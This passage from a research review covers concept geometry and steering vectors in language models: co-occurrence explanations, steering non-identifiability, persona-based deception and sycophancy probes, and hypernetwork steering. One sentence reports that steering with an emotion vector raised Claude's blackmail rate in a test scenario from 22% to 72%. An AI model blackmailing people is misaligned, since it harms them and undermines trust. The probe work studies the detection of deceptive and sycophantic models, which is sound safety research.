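The months still formed a circle in the right order after the co-occurrence of every pair of months was set to the chance level. This test used 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words and left out "May" when computing the components. The circle survived because other words also carry information about the season. For example, "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The eigenvalues for season grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas erasing the pairs of months changes only 144 entries in a very large table.

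This robustness weakens a common safeguard in studies of concept vectors, which is to remove the telltale words. Most of the vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues tested this way hardly changed, but the word-statistics view predicts the same result if hundreds of other words carry the same contrast.

However, the experiment changed the statistics behind word vectors, not the training data of a transformer. It shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the circle, and the match with Gemma makes it likely that Gemma's circle has the same origin. Training a small transformer on text with altered seasonal patterns would test this directly.

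### Hierarchies without a hierarchy mechanism

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extend the theory to nested categories, such as owl, bird and animal. They assume that words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet's tree of categories, and find that the average decline is roughly exponential. For regular trees, they prove that the leading components separate broad categories first, then narrower ones. In a small tree of organisms, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The output word vectors of Gemma 2B follow this pattern far more closely than shuffled ones.

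The result matters because Park et al. had explained a related pattern by its usefulness to the model. They found that the step from "animal" to "bird" is roughly at right angles to the vector for "animal", and argued that a model needs this to change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart computed vectors from only the fitted decline in co-occurrence, and these had nearly the same right angles. They conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The claim that function does not drive it goes further than their evidence, which shows that co-occurrence alone could produce the pattern but does not rule out usefulness playing a part when a transformer trains.

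### Emotions, pain and places from fixed word vectors

The Claude emotion study anticipated that simple embeddings might give a similar geometry. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) independently ran a related test of how well fixed word vectors can tell emotions apart. The original stories are not public, so the test used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another language model from the same prompt, which forbids naming the emotion. Barenholtz represented each story by the plain average of its words' vectors, which discards word order, and built emotion directions using the original study's method.

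On new topics, these directions had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, and classifying with them gave the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Even the fixed vector for the emotion's name, without any stories, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. Banning an emotion's name therefore doesn't remove the vocabulary that goes with it. Barenholtz measured how well the emotions separate, not how they are arranged, so the test doesn't show that fixed vectors have the same valence and arousal axes. Hollowell came closer to testing this with vectors from Gemma's embedding tables, which contained a fair amount of valence but little arousal.

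Language models have a clear advantage on other material. Static vectors distinguished descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, against 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. Static vectors only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while all 25 models could tell them apart. For the coordinates of places, averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and Llama-2-7B about 0.88. Barenholtz closed much of that gap by using vectors for Wikipedia articles, which already distinguish places that share a name. These vectors reached 0.79, against about 0.90 for Llama on the same places. Llama's remaining advantage was mostly precision, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448 for the article vectors.

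### Distance and direction among mathematical concepts

Emotions have no agreed definitions, so it is hard to tell what an emotion vector has missed. Gangloff chose mathematics because its concepts have exact relations, and collected 201 of them, including 101 structures such as groups, rings and trees. Gangloff arranged the structures in an inclusion graph, whose links run from a kind of structure to the more general kind that contains it, such as from fields to rings. A structure's ancestors are all the more general structures reachable through these links.

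Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Each concept vector is the average activation at the last token of those texts, minus the average over all concepts. Gangloff then measured how highly texts about one structure score on another structure's vector, with 1 as the level for texts about that other structure. These are the averages in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Steps apart in the graph | Scored on an ancestor | Scored on an unrelated structure |
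|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Scores fall with distance in both columns, so the vectors reflect how close two structures are. They do not reliably reflect inclusion. In four models, an ancestor outscored an unrelated structure at the same distance in 49–55% of comparisons. Texts about fields should also score higher on "ring" than texts about rings score on "field", but this order held for only 54–59% of pairs. Every confidence interval included 50%, but some reached about 65%, so the vectors may still weakly reflect the direction of inclusion. The high AUC for parents in the centering comparison came from distance, because the unrelated concepts there were far away in the graph.

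To test how much of this the words alone could produce, Gangloff repeated the whole analysis without a language model. Gangloff represented each text by its words and word pairs, weighted by how characteristic they are of that text, and compressed the result to 512 dimensions. Vectors built this way reflected distance as well as the model's vectors did and, like them, did not reflect inclusion. Gangloff then used a linear fit to predict the model's scores from the word-based scores and subtracted the predictions. The remaining scores no longer fell with distance.

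That is the strongest evidence in any of these families that a geometry found in activations adds nothing to the words of the texts, but it has two limits. Mathematicians use related words for related structures, so even a model that understood the subject very well would have scores that correlate with word statistics, and the linear fit would remove them too. Gangloff accepts that the comparison then can't distinguish understanding from word statistics. Using only the last token also puts the model at a disadvantage. Last-token vectors matched texts to their concepts with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79, while activations averaged over the whole text reached 0.95 to 0.97 and word statistics 0.98. The averaged activations also separated concepts better among texts with similar word-statistics scores, so the inclusion test might turn out differently with them.

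Gangloff argues that the vectors measure what a text is about. In an abelian group, the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter. The integers under addition are an example, and S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, is the standard counterexample. Yet texts about S₃ score higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers do, presumably because they discuss the order of operations so much. Similarly, "ℤ is not a field" scores about the same as "ℤ is a field" because both are about the same subject.

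A language model can represent more than the word counts of a statement. Gangloff trained a probe to predict whether statements such as "ℤ is a group" were true, then tested it on mathematical structures it had not been trained on. The test compared true statements with near misses, in which the object belongs to a more general structure but not to the one named. The AUC was about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. A probe on word counts, which ignore word order, reached at most 0.58.

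A modified concept vector captured much of this as well. Gangloff asked questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and recorded the activation at the object's name. The modified vector is the average activation for objects that belong to the structure minus the average for objects that don't. On held-out objects, it separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the ordinary vector. It still failed on most of the closest comparisons when Gangloff applied it to ordinary texts. The match with word statistics therefore came largely from how the vectors were built, and a different choice of texts, token and baseline revealed structure that word counts miss.

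### Origin and use

One reply to the word-statistics view is that a structure can come from text and still be used by the model. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, point to the circles, because Joshua Engels and colleagues had found causal evidence that models use them. Karkada and colleagues agree, and cite addition that wraps around, such as working out which month is five months after November.

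Steering separates the emotion vectors from the mathematical ones in this respect. Gangloff added each concept vector to the activations on fixed texts and ranked all tokens by how much more likely they became. The table gives the median rank of the concept's name, over two steering strengths:

| Concepts | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
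| Mathematical concepts named by a common word ("ring") | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Other mathematical concepts | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

The explanation fits well. The vector for a mathematical concept is almost perpendicular to the direction that most increases the probability of its name, while emotion vectors have a small but consistent component along the direction for their own names. However, many of the names have several tokens, and for those Gangloff could track only the first.

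The mathematical vectors affected generated text only in a narrow range of strengths and only where the concept was already relevant. Adding the vector for a more general concept to texts about a special case raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to about 0.7 per 100 words, and a judge model did not detect the change. The name almost never appeared in answers to unrelated questions. Emotion vectors had much larger effects in Claude, where one raised the blackmail rate in a test scenario from 22% to 72% at a lower relative strength. Gangloff calls this comparison only indicative because the models and measurements differ.

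Word statistics can reproduce much of both families, but only one family steers well. A match between word statistics and a geometry is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses that geometry. Steering doesn't fully rule out the word-statistics view either, because an emotion vector might work by making the emotion's vocabulary more likely. A sharper experiment would split each vector into the part that word statistics predict and the part they don't, then steer with each. Barenholtz made a similar split for places, but only to test probes. Removing the predictable part took away at most a third of the variance in Llama's activations but cut the R² for latitude from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39.

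Co-occurrence also doesn't fully explain what happens between the first layer and the last. Adler and colleagues averaged each attention head's behavior over a corpus to measure how strongly one word typically attends to another. Starting from the input embeddings, they used these averages and the model's own MLPs to predict each word's average activation at every layer. The method worked in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B and predicted activations better than a version based on co-occurrence. Early in the training of three Pythia models, they could replace every head with its average without making prediction worse. This stopped being possible at about the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the prompt. Simple statistics may therefore describe a model almost completely early in training, but capture only its average behavior once it is trained.

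### Which families have faced a word-statistics control

Gangloff's control is the most thorough because it repeats each analysis on the words of the same texts and then tests what is left. In Hollowell's control for the Gemma emotion vectors, word counts did about as well as the activations, but the control covers only the matching of emotions between models. Scherbakov and colleagues used word counts to tell apart the two sides of single concept pairs. A fuller control would compare the whole table of 1,036 × 1,036 cosines with one built from word counts.

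Van der Ben and colleagues varied the stories instead of removing their vocabulary. Both models showed arousal more clearly with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't come from each model doing best on its own writing. The choice of stories therefore matters, but this result doesn't establish whether their vocabulary is the reason.

For Claude's emotion vectors, the only vocabulary control described here that used fixed word vectors is Barenholtz's, which used substitute stories. It doesn't address some of the original evidence. In the Tylenol prompt, for example, only one digit changes, so an average of word vectors could hardly account for the jump in the "terrified" vector. Prompts like these change the situation but almost none of the words, so they are a better test than banning particular words.

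A researcher could easily check the character vectors in the same way as Gangloff's. Ghosts and bards produce different prose from analysts, so the researcher could build "role vectors" from the word counts of the same responses to see whether their first component also runs from consultants to ghosts. For truth probes, the useful control is a set of true and false statements that use the same words in a different order, such as "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Paris".

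## The view that different vectors can have the same effect

Researchers usually assume that vectors pointing in different directions have different effects on a model. In 2024, a researcher found an exception in a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, where more than 800 steering vectors, all at right angles to each other, each made the model answer in code. If many different vectors can produce the same behavior, the arrangement of a family of vectors may reveal little about how the model organises its concepts.

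### More than 800 ways to write code

The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that made the model reply in Python when added at layer 8. The researcher then searched for a second vector that led to nearly the same activations at layer 16, adjusting it little by little. After each adjustment, the researcher removed any part of it that lay along the vectors already found. Repeating the search gave a set of mutually perpendicular vectors.

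The full run found 1,558 vectors before the search began to return vectors of almost no length. Any search could find at most 2,048, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Only the first 800 or so reliably produced code, some of it in languages other than Python. With vectors after about the thousandth, the model mostly answered or declined in plain prose.

Perhaps the model has a single "true" code direction, d, and each vector works because a small part of it lies along d. Geometry limits how large that part can be. If e₁, …, e_m are perpendicular vectors of length one, and d also has length one, then

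(e₁·d)² + (e₂·d)² + … + (e_m·d)² ≤ 1

These dot products are cosines, so the vectors can't all have a cosine with d above 1/√m. Eleven perpendicular vectors could all have a cosine of 0.3 with d, but 800 can't all exceed 0.035, and 1,558 can't all exceed 0.025. Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.022, so most of the code vectors can be only slightly more aligned with d than random vectors are.

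A tiny cosine with d might still be enough if the vector is long. The new vectors had lengths of around 20 and stopped working when the researcher shortened them to 7. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activations by 0.7 along d. The original vector, at length 7, would move them just as far with a cosine of 0.1. But if a movement of 0.7 is enough, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code, which would be easy to check.

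Averaging the vectors gives more direct evidence against a single direction d. If every vector moves the activations by 0.7 along d, so does their average, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel. But the average of the first 20 vectors produced code only after the researcher scaled it back up to the length of a single vector, which also increased its part along d. So the effect is not simply proportional to a vector's part along one direction.

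The researcher and others who discussed the result had several more explanations:

- The model may store common concepts redundantly, so that it can combine "code" with many other concepts and use whichever version interferes least. More common concepts should then have more vectors.
- The vectors may be artificial inputs that trigger the behavior but never occur in normal use. Their length suggests this, although the search did nothing to keep them short.
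- Each vector may make one code-related token more likely, after which the model simply continues in code.
- Many directions may hardly affect the model, so the search can add a lot of them to a vector without changing the result. In GPT-2, steering in uniformly random directions had much less effect than steering in random directions with the same spread as real activations.

After reading more of the outputs, the researcher concluded that rarer behaviors, such as replying as an alien species, had about 800 equivalent vectors each, as code did. Code had at first appeared to have more, which seemed to favor redundancy. A similar number for every behavior is easier to explain if that number depends on the model's unused directions rather than on the concept.

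If 800 perpendicular vectors had exactly the same effect through a linear map, that map would send the difference between any two of them to zero. At least 799 independent directions, or 39% of the residual stream's dimensions, would then have no effect through that map.

### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a general argument. Let o be the list of logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For a small steering strength α,

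o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is a Jacobian, as in the relation decoders, but here it contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the entries of h. Its kernel is the set of vectors u for which Ju = 0. If u is in the kernel, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u change the logits in the same way to first order. The same is true if we add any multiple of u to v, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect, and nobody could tell from the model's behavior which one is "real".

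The algebra is correct, but it requires J to have a nonzero vector u in its kernel. J has one row for every token in the vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and one column for every dimension of the residual stream, typically 2,000 to 8,000. A vector in the kernel must satisfy one equation per row, and with so many more equations than unknowns, the only solution may be u = 0. J also changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on every prompt, so u would have to be in the kernel for every prompt.

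They rely instead on a low effective rank, which ignores directions whose effect falls below some threshold, even if it isn't zero. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the exact Jacobian of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples. A layer's most amplified direction typically had between a hundred and a million times the gain of its least amplified one. These ratios are large but finite, so a layer does not erase any direction completely.

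The differences in gain add up over many layers. Out of 4,096 dimensions, the last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436, while all 32 layers together had one of 6.7. Training seems to produce this bottleneck, since the effective rank of another model, OLMo 3 7B, was 326 when untrained and about 42 after training. A direction with a hundredth of the gain barely counts toward these figures, but a vector a hundred times as long in that direction has the same first-order effect. This may be why the extra code vectors had to be so long. The calculation also leaves out effects that pass between tokens through attention.

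A direction that hardly matters for one text may matter for another. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimated that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B affect the output when effects are averaged over ordinary text. The estimate is indirect, extrapolated from the number of influential features in sparse autoencoders of increasing size. Its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and the upper end is more than twice the number of dimensions in the layer. This is weak evidence against a large set of directions that don't affect the output on any text.

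### Equivalent effects or weak ones

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their argument on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including formality and politeness. For each trait, they built one vector as a difference in means and another as the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. They then steered with each vector and used classifiers to score the outputs for the trait.

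Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the difference between the two sets of scores with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d below 0.2 in absolute value is negligible. Eight of the ten cases fell below that threshold, and the largest absolute value was 0.25. They conclude that vectors pointing in very different directions have equivalent effects.

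Two vectors could also count as equivalent because their effects are weak. If one raises politeness by 0.15 standard deviations and the other does nothing, they differ by only 0.15 and pass as equivalent. This is a serious possibility for Llama's sentiment vectors, whose scores differed by only 0.19 even though their cosine was −0.54, meaning that they point partly away from each other. Either two partly opposed vectors both make text more positive, or neither changes it much. Comparing steered with unsteered text would help settle this, but the published tables of trait scores compare only steered outputs with each other.

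Another experiment added a random direction u, perpendicular to v, and compared v with v + u on 100 prompts. The average size of d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 100 independent outputs on each side, chance would give about 0.11, so u had no clear effect on the trait scores. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to whatever controls politeness, so this result doesn't require a kernel. Across different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but more noise would increase the standard deviation, which would tend to make d smaller.

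Their own measurements of the logits suggest that u does affect the model. The table shows how far adding u moved the logits, divided by how far steering with v had moved them, with u scaled to the same length as v.

| Trait | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Truthfulness | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| Politeness | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Agreeableness | 0.85 | 0.71 |

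If u were in the kernel, these numbers would be close to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that adding u to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v subtracts v and adds a vector roughly at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the resulting change is √2 times as long as u, so the ratio would be 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction.

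Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that 86–94% of the activation space is inert, but they measured where the activations of 200 prompts vary, not which directions affect the output. With 200 prompts, at least 95% of the directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space have no variance, whether or not they affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions match the kernel of J.

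### The same average with different results

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives better evidence that different vectors can work equally well. It examines why steering succeeds for some behaviors and fails for others, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. For each behavior, Braun built difference-in-means vectors with seven prompt templates, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction and five examples.

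Vectors for the same behavior had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the templates. Sampling error can't explain the low values, because resampling the data for one template gave cosines above 0.99. Some of the difference comes from where Braun recorded activations, which was at the answer token when a template included the answer and just before the answer when it didn't.

All seven templates shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one template were usually easy to steer with the others, with rank correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of templates. But the correlations on individual questions were much lower and sometimes negative. Steering moved 29–43% of answers in the wrong direction, depending on the template. The vectors therefore succeed at similar rates but on different questions.

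Braun's main finding is that steering works better for behaviors whose training prompt pairs produce activation differences that point in similar directions. It also works better when the activations for the two answers form well-separated groups along the steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average difference vector for the most steerable behaviors, and more than four times as long for the least steerable, whose differences largely cancelled out when averaged. Braun suggests that each template gives a different linear approximation to a nonlinear representation. This explanation fits the mixed results on individual questions better than exact equivalence does, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

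Vectors can also have the same intended effect but different side effects. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the strength of several steering methods until each had the same effect on a verb form, such as changing "run" to "runs". They then measured how much each method disturbed the probabilities of unrelated words. In GPT-2 small, existing methods typically disturbed these probabilities 1.4 to 6.5 times as much as a new method designed to minimise the disturbance. In two models with 8 billion parameters, they did so 1.8 to 3.6 times as much. In theory, vectors that differ only by a direction in the kernel should cause equal disturbance, so the vectors that researchers use differ by more than that.

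Vectors that perform similarly can also work through different mechanisms. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors trained at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its reasoning. They performed about equally well, but steering at the last layer shifted the final activations in a different direction from steering at earlier layers. The cosine similarity between the two shifts was around 0.21.

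Parts of a steering vector that seem irrelevant can still affect the result. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports an experiment that split a steering vector into a part along the concept difference for a particular text and a part perpendicular to it. Shrinking the perpendicular part made the concept appear only at higher steering strengths.

### Reading and writing along different directions

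A concept can also have two directions in the same model, one for detecting it and one for producing it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that these can be almost perpendicular. They assume that the activations are a sum of features,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where z_i is the strength of feature i, between −1 and 1, and a_i is its representation vector. Only a few features are active in any one text. A probe b_i should return z_i, which requires b_i·a_i to be close to 1 and b_i·a_j to be close to 0 for every other feature j. Nothing here requires b_i to point along a_i, or a_i to be perpendicular to a_j.

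Their example starts with a set of nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, consisting of a vector c_i for each feature and two extra vectors, a* and b*. Now let

a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*

The vectors a* and b* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every c_i, so the dot product b_i·a_j is still about 1 when i = j and about 0 otherwise, and all the probes work. But with λ = 3, a feature's probe and its representation vector have a cosine of 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of 0.9. Someone comparing cosines would conclude that all the features are nearly the same and that none of the probes matches its own feature.

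The vectors have to be long for this to happen. Garg and colleagues prove that if no a_i or b_i is longer than γ, and the probes' errors stay below ε, then

cosine of a_i and b_i ≥ (1 − ε)/γ²

With γ = 1 and negligible errors, a feature's two vectors must coincide, and different features must be perpendicular. In the example, the vectors have length √10, so the guaranteed cosine is only 0.1, which equals the actual cosine.

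The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't establish what trained models do. Like the vectors in its example, real concept vectors often share a large component before centering. In the example, centering would reveal the true structure, because it removes the shared component λa* from every representation vector and leaves the nearly perpendicular c_i. A milder split between reading and writing occurs in mathematics, where concept vectors detect a topic but are almost perpendicular to the direction that makes the model name it.

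### What this means for low-rank families

A family that needs many directions may have only a few effects. The 800 code vectors fill 800 dimensions and produce one behavior. Similarly, vectors for 11 kinds of refusal differ in direction but have much the same effect on how often a model refuses. The shared part can be small, as in these two invented vectors:

v₁ = (1, 3.6, 0) and v₂ = (1, 0, 3.6)

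Suppose seven vectors have the same first coordinate and are otherwise unrelated. Each has a cosine of 0.27 with the first axis, so any two have a cosine of 0.07 with each other, the lowest that Braun found between templates. If the model responds only to the first coordinate, the vectors still have identical effects. Averaging them helps to find that coordinate because the unrelated parts shrink, and the average has a cosine of 0.59 with the first axis. Centering them would remove the coordinate, because it subtracts the average from each vector.

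Conversely, a family with few large components can still have many effects, because the rest of the model may amplify the small ones. Suppose one component holds 99% of a family's variance and another holds 1%, but the rest of the model amplifies the smaller one 20 times as strongly. Variance grows with the square of the gain, so the smaller component accounts for about 80% of the output variance. Differences in gain of this size are plausible, given the ratios that Fernando and Guitchounts measured within single layers.

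Steering vectors may clearly share a direction and still have no effect on behavior. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors built from different datasets to change how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, but steering with them did not change the model's behavior.

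The geometry of a family of vectors is not arbitrary, even though different vectors can have the same effect. Non-identifiability is a problem for anyone who infers a vector from behavior alone. A difference-in-means vector is computed from activations, and with enough texts the procedure gives almost the same vector each time. Its position relative to other vectors reflects the model's activations on those texts. However, successful steering with the vector doesn't show that it is the only direction the model could use for the concept, or that its distance from other vectors matters to the model's computation.

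A researcher can connect the geometry to behavior by comparing the vectors' effects as well as the vectors themselves. One way is to compute Jv for every member of the family, average over many prompts, and find the principal components of the results. If describing 171 emotion vectors took 20 components but describing their effects took only three, most of the differences between the vectors would have little influence on the output. A more direct test is to rebuild each vector from the family's leading components and steer with the rebuilt version. This test should compare individual prompts, because Braun's results show that two vectors can have the same average success while working on different questions.

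## Whether shared coordinates help with new concepts and new situations

The five views imply different results for concepts outside the family. If a model uses a few axes to organise its concepts, those axes should help researchers detect or steer concepts that weren't used to find them. The axes should help much less elsewhere if they come from one set of stories or prompts.

Success with a new concept is also weaker evidence of shared coordinates when the concept closely resembles a known one. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.94 between the vectors for warmth and empathy, so a warmth vector can serve as a decent empathy vector. Interpolating between such similar concepts would work under almost any of the views. Steering a model toward legal prose with emotion vectors would be much better evidence. The network that Christ and colleagues trained on general relations could handle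 a new relation only if it had been trained on a very similar one.

### Probes in persona coordinates

A probe for deception often fails on new data because it has learned quirks of its training set. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars test whether the axes of a persona family exclude those quirks. They follow the procedure behind the Assistant Axis, but with characters chosen for one behavior. Their deception family has eight characters who mislead by omission (such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper), seven who insist on full disclosure (such as a whistleblower and an archivist), and the default assistant.

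Llama 3.2 3B answered ten questions as each character, for example about what to tell someone taking over a troubled project. Mahadik and Skapars computed a vector for each character from the layer-14 activations, then computed the family's principal components. They built a second family for sycophancy, with five flatterers, five blunt critics and the default assistant. PC1 cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones in both families, which is unsurprising because Mahadik and Skapars had picked the characters to differ in this way.

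They used the families in three ways:

- as a contrast vector from the harmless characters to the harmful ones, which gives each text a score;
- as a PC1 score, which works the same way but needs no labels for the characters;
- as coordinates for a small probe, which sees only a text's positions on the first three components and learns from labelled texts in one dataset.

The tests covered five deception datasets, including role-play and instructed lying, and five sycophancy datasets. The contrast vector and PC1 transferred to them most consistently, while later components were useful only for some. When the training and test datasets differed, the small probes beat ordinary probes on most pairs, especially where the ordinary probes did badly. They did worse on some pairs where the ordinary probes were good, and on some where the training and test texts came from the same dataset. Reducing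 thousands of dimensions to three apparently removes useful information along with the quirks.

The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and persona coordinates mainly improved transfer between clusters. Mahadik and Skapars also combined both families into one with 13 harmful and 12 harmless characters. The combined family's components improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy, the most distant transfer in the study. Mahadik and Skapars report similar patterns in Llama 3 8B.

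It's hard to tell how much the personas themselves contribute. Mahadik and Skapars had only 22 to 40 texts in each sycophancy test set, and even with 40 texts, an AUC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08. Also, according to the caption for the deception results, the gains come from PC1 alone. With a single coordinate, training can only set which end counts as deceptive, so if the untrained PC1 score has an AUC of x, the trained probe's AUC is either x or 1 − x.

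Mahadik and Skapars plotted comparisons with random directions and with principal components of the datasets. The comparison with principal components is more informative, because any reduction to a few dimensions might remove quirks. Another useful control would be coordinates from characters unrelated to deception, such as pirates and tax consultants. They also explored several other sets of deceptive characters. If they chose the final set by how well it transferred, the gains are probably somewhat too high.

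### A network that writes steering vectors

Steering allows a test with thousands of concepts. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces parameters for another network. Theirs reads a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and writes a steering vector for it:

1. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model it will steer, without the last layers, and reads the description.
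2. At each of its layers, an attention module also reads the steered model's activations on the user's prompt.
3. A small network turns the vector at the description's last token into a steering vector.
4. The steered model adds this vector to its residual stream at layer 20, at every token.

Training updates only the hypernetwork, so that its vectors make the steered model more likely to produce a sample response showing the concept. The roughly 16,000 descriptions are labels of sparse autoencoder features from AXBENCH. A judge model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the user's prompt and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the final score zero.

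| Method | Gemma 2 2B, seen concepts | Gemma 2 2B, new concepts | Gemma 2 9B, seen concepts | Gemma 2 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | — | 0.322 | — |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one vector per concept) | 0.509 | — | 0.630 | — |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and text of the prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
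| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The full version scored higher on new concepts than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it had been trained on, but lower than asking the model for the concept. The description-only version is more relevant to shared structure because it produces one fixed vector per concept. In the 2B model, it matched ReFT-r1 on seen concepts and scored 27% lower on new ones. A description therefore predicts much of a useful vector, but not all. Most of the full version's advantage comes from adapting the vector to the prompt.

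Scores on new concepts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts. If a handful of axes captured these concepts, a few hundred examples might be enough to learn where a description falls on them. Scores kept improving up to 16,000 training concepts, which fits better with the network using ever closer neighbours, although a network this large may need many examples in any case.

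Sun and colleagues also looked for geometric structure in 2,500 of the vectors that HyperSteer generated. In the full version, vectors for the same concept were similar, but so were many vectors for different concepts, apparently because the prompts shared templates and wording. Their initial experiments found no geometric structure among vectors for the same concept, which they attribute to the similarity of the test prompts. They relied partly on two-dimensional plots, which could easily miss structure with dozens of dimensions. Still, a network can generate working vectors for new concepts without the vectors showing any obvious common structure.

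### Successors and prompts in other languages

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace the single vector with a short path. Their method, FLAS, moves the activations in three steps and recomputes the direction each time:

new h = h + (T/3) × v(h, t, c)

Here c is the concept's description, t is the time along the path, v is the learned direction and T sets the strength. FLAS scored 1.015 on new concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 1.113 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. The small lead in the 9B model is doubtful. AXBENCH's list of held-out concepts isn't public, so Jin and colleagues drew their own sample of 100 and compared their results with published scores. The 95% interval around their 2B score was about ±0.05, more than twice the 9B lead.

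The paths for all concepts start in a shared direction and then bend toward regions specific to each concept. This pattern fits the view that general and specific directions coexist, but the training may encourage it. Jin and colleagues penalise the network for giving different concepts similar directions at the last step, but not at earlier steps. Plotting the paths for a network trained without this penalty would show how much of the bend remains.

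New situations are harder for both methods. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, trained 23 methods on English data and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They divided each method's average gain in those languages by its gain in English. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Share of the gain retained |
|---|---|
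| Prompting | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 0.92 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.66 |
| HyperSteer | 0.57 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 0.43 |

HyperSteer expressed the concepts as strongly as before, but its responses strayed much further from what the user had asked. FLAS also lost more than half of its effect on the concept. Training one network on many concepts therefore gave no clear advantage over separate vectors when the prompts changed. Yang and colleagues also found that no activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects overall.

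*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports better transfer with a single adapter trained on many concepts. Without further training, the adapter beat prompting on AXBENCH in six models, and it beat the best earlier method on a test of making models answer in a given language. The adapter's weights stay fixed, so the concept has to reach the model through its input. MetaSteer may therefore mostly teach a model to follow requests for a concept, which doesn't require shared coordinates.

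MetaSteer was also tested in bargaining games, to see whether emotions such as anger changed the model's choices in the same direction as people's. The directions matched in an average of 17.8 out of 30 comparisons across the six models. Random changes would match in 15 on average, so this more distant transfer is weak.

### How new the new concepts are

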